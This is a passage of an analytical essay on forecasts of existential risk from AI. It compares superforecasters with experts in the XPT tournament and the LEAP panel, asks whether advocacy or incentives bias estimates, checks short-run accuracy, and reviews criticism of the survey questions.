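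Rosenberg and colleagues also found more general differences in outlook. Sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the many species that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter under FRI's summary said we can't call this a general outlook without knowing whether the concerned group trusts such arguments on other subjects. If they do so only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another commenter replied that the concerned group has to argue this way, because anyone predicting something new must explain why this time will be different, while a sceptic can point out that humanity has never gone extinct.

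### Who has a stake in the answer

In the same discussion, a commenter argued that AI safety researchers have a stronger motive to believe in the risk than superforecasters have to dismiss it. If the researchers are right, they may be among the most important people in history, and stories about saving the world from an apocalypse give people a strong sense of meaning. A superforecaster would lose very little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. The commenter therefore found it telling that the superforecasters, who were good at forecasting and had no strong reason to resist, had hardly moved.

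I think this is a fair point about incentives, but it understates what superforecasters could lose.

 

Superforecasters owe their standing to a method of starting from base rates and distrusting dramatic stories. If that method failed on the most important question they had faced, their record on elections and wars would look less impressive. The concerned participants also had a reason to want a low estimate, since they presumably wanted to survive. We can't infer from this how strongly any of these motives affected anyone's forecast.

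In a 2025 forum debate about whether working as a moderate in AI safety helps people think clearly, one critic argued that moderates have learned to believe reasonable-sounding things. The critic gave two examples of estimates they considered obviously foolish: a forecast that put human-level AI at around 2050 and Carlsmith's 5% estimate of existential risk. On this view, social pressure can lower estimates, just as commitment to a cause can raise them.

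Other participants disagreed. One pointed out that a person can favour moderate tactics without holding moderate beliefs. Another said the critic had misdescribed a step in Carlsmith's argument. A third said that calling a mistake obvious in hindsight proves little, and that forecasters deserve credit for predictions made in advance. The critic's mechanism is plausible, but it explains the superforecasters' 0.38% less well than it would explain a cluster of estimates around 5%, because few people in AI safety would regard 0.38% as a safe middle position.

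Money could also influence opinions on either side. Field contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Yampolskiy has written books about the dangers of AI, and LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when Field's survey appeared. Each man's work could have shaped his opinion or resulted from it. A commercial interest in AI doesn't always lead people to play down the danger, since the heads of several leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Financial interest is also a poor explanation for the XPT gap unless many of the superforecasters had money in AI, and FRI has given no sign that they did.

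### Committed forecasters outside AI

Questions with known answers are a better test of whether commitment makes forecasts worse. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock analysed predictions he had collected over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He distinguished "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big idea, from "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt all of them. The hedgehogs were less accurate, especially on long-range forecasts in their own specialities. Whether a forecaster was on the left or the right mattered much less.

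The worst results came from people with a favourite theory, forecasting on their own subject over long periods, which looks like what FRI's hypothesis predicts. But having one big idea is different from having a cause, since an AI safety campaigner can be a fox and someone who believes that technology always turns out well can be a hedgehog. In a later study cited by Rosenberg and colleagues, Tetlock and others found that experts beat simple base rates even over 25 years on some kinds of political question, though they were much less accurate than over two years or less.

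Tetlock's experts chose their own theories, so his results can't show whether commitment caused the errors. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), an experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, provides more direct evidence because it assigned people to sides at random. Pairs of participants received the same documents from a lawsuit over a road accident, with one representing the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each predicted how much a judge would award and could earn money for accuracy. Those representing plaintiffs predicted larger awards. The difference was much smaller when participants learned their side only after reading the documents, which suggests that having a side changed how they read the evidence.

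Random assignment rules out selection, and the payment gave participants a reason to report what they believed. The experiment therefore shows that taking a side can bias a sincere forecast, even when the side is arbitrary and the role is brief. It doesn't measure how large the effect is among people who have spent ten years working on AI risk or dismissing it. FRI could run a similar experiment with superforecasters. It could give them a new file of evidence about an unfamiliar risk, assign half of them to argue that the risk is serious and half that it isn't, and then pay them for accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within a year.

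## Forecast accuracy and expert panels since 2022

If commitment to a cause damages people's judgement in general, people worried about existential risk should also do worse on ordinary forecasts. By mid-2025, enough of the XPT's shorter-run questions had answers for FRI to check forecasts against outcomes. In September 2025 it published an analysis of 38 of 172 questions (presumably counting each part of the tournament's 59 questions separately). The 38 covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

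The Forecasting Research Institute compared each forecast with the outcome and expressed differences in accuracy in standard deviations, which puts questions about dollars, tonnes and probabilities on one scale. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the scores follow a bell curve, that is the distance between the 50th percentile and the 57th. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

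Individual superforecasters and experts were no more accurate than two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend algorithm. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Cautious forecasters score well on such questions, and those who correctly expect an upheaval get little credit.

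### AI progress and climate technology

On AI, both groups expected too little. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
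| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, which probably explains all four results. It is therefore safer to count them as one result that favours the experts by a factor of two to four. Multiplying the four probabilities together would give a factor of about 65, but that treats the questions as independent.

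An advantage of this size may have little effect on an overall score. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, penalises forecasters by the square of their error. Someone who gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance loses 0.95 points, and someone who gave it 8.6% loses 0.84. Averaged over 38 questions, the difference is about 0.003.

The experts also did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 600,000 from experts and 320,000 from superforecasters.

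The experts therefore expected faster technological change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for hydrogen. This general expectation, as well as knowledge of AI, may partly explain their better AI forecasts. The climate errors don't look like a habit of exaggerating danger, because cheap hydrogen would make climate change easier to limit. An expert who wanted more investment in hydrogen might still have had a motive to predict low prices. These comparisons use expert status as a proxy for advocacy, and FRI had recruited only nine climate experts.

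### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about extinction

FRI also sorted participants into four groups by their short-run accuracy and compared the groups' risk estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and long-term risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A high risk estimate serves as the proxy for advocacy in this comparison.

This is some evidence against the idea that worried people are careless forecasters in general, but it doesn't rule out a bias that affects only their own cause. It also weakens the case for trusting the low estimates of participants who best predicted other people's answers, because those who best predicted events did not tend to give low estimates.

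A weak relationship could have gone unnoticed. With 169 participants, a correlation smaller than about 0.15 wouldn't reach the usual threshold for significance. Thirty-eight questions also give a noisy measure of someone's skill, which pulls correlations towards zero.

Even a perfect measure of short-run accuracy would leave most of the disagreement about extinction unresolved. Suppose two forecasters, Maya and Tom, both give an 80% chance that AI will surpass people at nearly everything by 2100. Maya thinks the chance of extinction would then be 12.5%, while Tom thinks it would be 0.5%, so their overall estimates are 10% and 0.4%. After seeing benchmark results, both become certain that such AI will arrive, which raises Maya's estimate to 12.5% and Tom's to 0.5%. They were equally wrong about AI's abilities, and their estimates of extinction risk still differ by a factor of 25.

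The Olympiad result is evidence about whether very capable AI will arrive, but it provides little evidence about whether such systems will act on the goals people give them or whether governments will restrict them in time. Being right or wrong about capabilities therefore doesn't settle whether someone is too worried about extinction or not worried enough.

One well-known advocate's record shows a similar split. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI warning *AI 2027*, published a year-by-year forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Nardo (2026) finds in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that its technical predictions mostly held up, including the progression from chatbots to models that write notes to themselves and then to agents, but that most of its predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture did not. The forecast is famous partly because so much of it came true,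 so it isn't a fair sample of advocates' forecasts. The split still matters because an estimate of extinction risk depends on political predictions as well as technical ones.

More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people, exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A yes would be further evidence that the experts forecast AI capabilities better, but it would not change Maya's or Tom's position.

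### A new panel

In June 2025 FRI began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is due to survey the same people every month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts, made up of 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. FRI also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, and reweights the public's answers to match the US population.

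FRI chose the experts largely for professional standing. More than half of the computer scientists are professors, mostly at leading universities, and 20 of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. This should make LEAP less dependent than the XPT on people who volunteer because existential risk interests them, though busy experts can still decline. As in the XPT, expert status is the proxy for advocacy. Panelists put in much less effort than XPT participants did, spending a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

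The mix of professions allows a rough check on whether people's jobs influence their forecasts. Economists have a reputation for doubting that AI will progress quickly, and employees of AI companies have a financial interest in believing that it will. In the first three surveys, FRI compared each pair of professions on each question about progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 5%. This is evidence against a large effect of profession on forecasts of progress. The comparisons don't cover forecasts of extinction and can't detect a motive that all four professions share.

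*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that questioning the same panel repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise. Repeated questioning also helps with the problem of dropouts, which made changes in the XPT's medians hard to interpret. In the spring of 2026, FRI repeated a question from the first survey and compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times. The question uses the Technological Richter Scale, on which the statistician Nate Silver ranks inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

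In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average level that superforecasters expected AI to reach by 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between the groups fell by about half. Assuming that AGI arrives this century, superforecasters gave a slightly earlier median date for it than experts did, 2047 compared with 2050. In the XPT, which used a different definition of advanced AI, the superforecasters' date had been 14 years later than the experts'.

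Superforecasters were evidently willing to change their minds about AI's importance, although they also had more to correct. This makes it less plausible that they had a fixed dislike of dramatic predictions. But forecasters can expect AI to have a greater impact without expecting it to be more dangerous. About 70% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts.

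Both groups have continued to underestimate AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared LEAP and other forecasts with what happened, and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. The median LEAP expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one that was found by AI.

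Todd, a panel member, co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism that encourages people to work on AI risk. He is therefore closer to being an advocate than most experts are. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Todd concludes that the heads of AI companies were the main group to expect too much, and only by a little. One person's review of his own and other people's forecasts is weak evidence about advocates in general, but it gives no sign that community ties led him to exaggerate AI's abilities.

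### Criticism of the panel's questions

The first LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that each description best matched what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, and FRI reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Critics on a forum for effective altruists pointed out that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best guess at the share is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or about 23%, more than double her probability of rapid progress. One superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading the question, and others probably did too, so nobody knows exactly what the panel's 23% measures.

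FRI corrected its report and public summary to say that experts expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". Its researchers defended the original design because asking about the panel's future votes lets them score and reward an answer that would otherwise be a matter of opinion. Reciprocal scoring has the same advantage and a similar drawback. The 2026 question on AGI avoided the confusion by asking for the probability that more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists.

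The critics also objected that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress, such as robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes, which could lead respondents to expect more. An FRI researcher replied that "best match" also covered outcomes slower than the slow scenario, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. The objections concerned one of the survey's 18 questions.

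FRI's summaries have also drawn criticism. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) says that a blog post about a later survey left out the full report's nuance about when AI would beat superforecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in that question.

### Forecasts of catastrophe in 2026

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the panel about harm from AI. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the public 35%. Superforecasters therefore don't dismiss every warning about AI. But a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would involve about 800 million deaths, 16 million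 times as many as this question required, so we can learn little from these answers about how the groups compare on catastrophic risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also asked for the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI, with almost the same death toll and time limit as in the XPT. In the table below, the estimates in the first row are conditional on slow AI progress by 2030, and those in the last row on rapid progress. The middle row, from FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), gives estimates that are not conditional on the speed of progress.

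| Experts' median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

FRI's announcements give these medians only for experts, so they don't show whether superforecasters have moved closer to experts on catastrophe. The superforecasters' answers for the rapid scenario would be especially informative, because both groups would be assuming the same speed of progress and any remaining gap would come from disagreement about how dangerous such AI is.

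The experts' higher estimates under rapid progress don't seem to reflect general pessimism. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the next survey, in which the median expert expected US life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow.

The LEAP experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, less than half the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 10%, close to the XPT superforecasters' 9% and half the XPT experts' 20%. The drop in the experts' estimates is surprising because AI advanced faster than expected in between. We would see this drop if the XPT had attracted unusually worried experts and LEAP had not.

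But the people, dates and questions all differed. LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers, while the 12% came from AI experts alone. Four years of news could have raised estimates or lowered them, for example by making regulation look more likely. The LEAP question was about catastrophes caused directly by AI, so some panelists may have left out a war that AI helped to start.

Definitions can affect estimates even more than this. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that a panel of 272 experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. By contrast, LEAP's experts gave 0.3% by 2030. The areas in the MIT study include fraud and loss of privacy, so "catastrophic" presumably covered much smaller harms than the death of a tenth of humanity.

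FRI has also begun collecting forecasts from AI models, which have no careers or friendships at stake. In September 2026, the median forecast of four leading models was a 12.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, almost the same as the XPT's AI experts gave. These forecasts aren't independent evidence, though, because the models were trained on text by advocates and sceptics, probably including accounts of the XPT. One model matched superforecasters on FRI's forecasting benchmark in July 2026, but the benchmark can't yet test estimates for 2100 because it can score a forecast only once the outcome is known.
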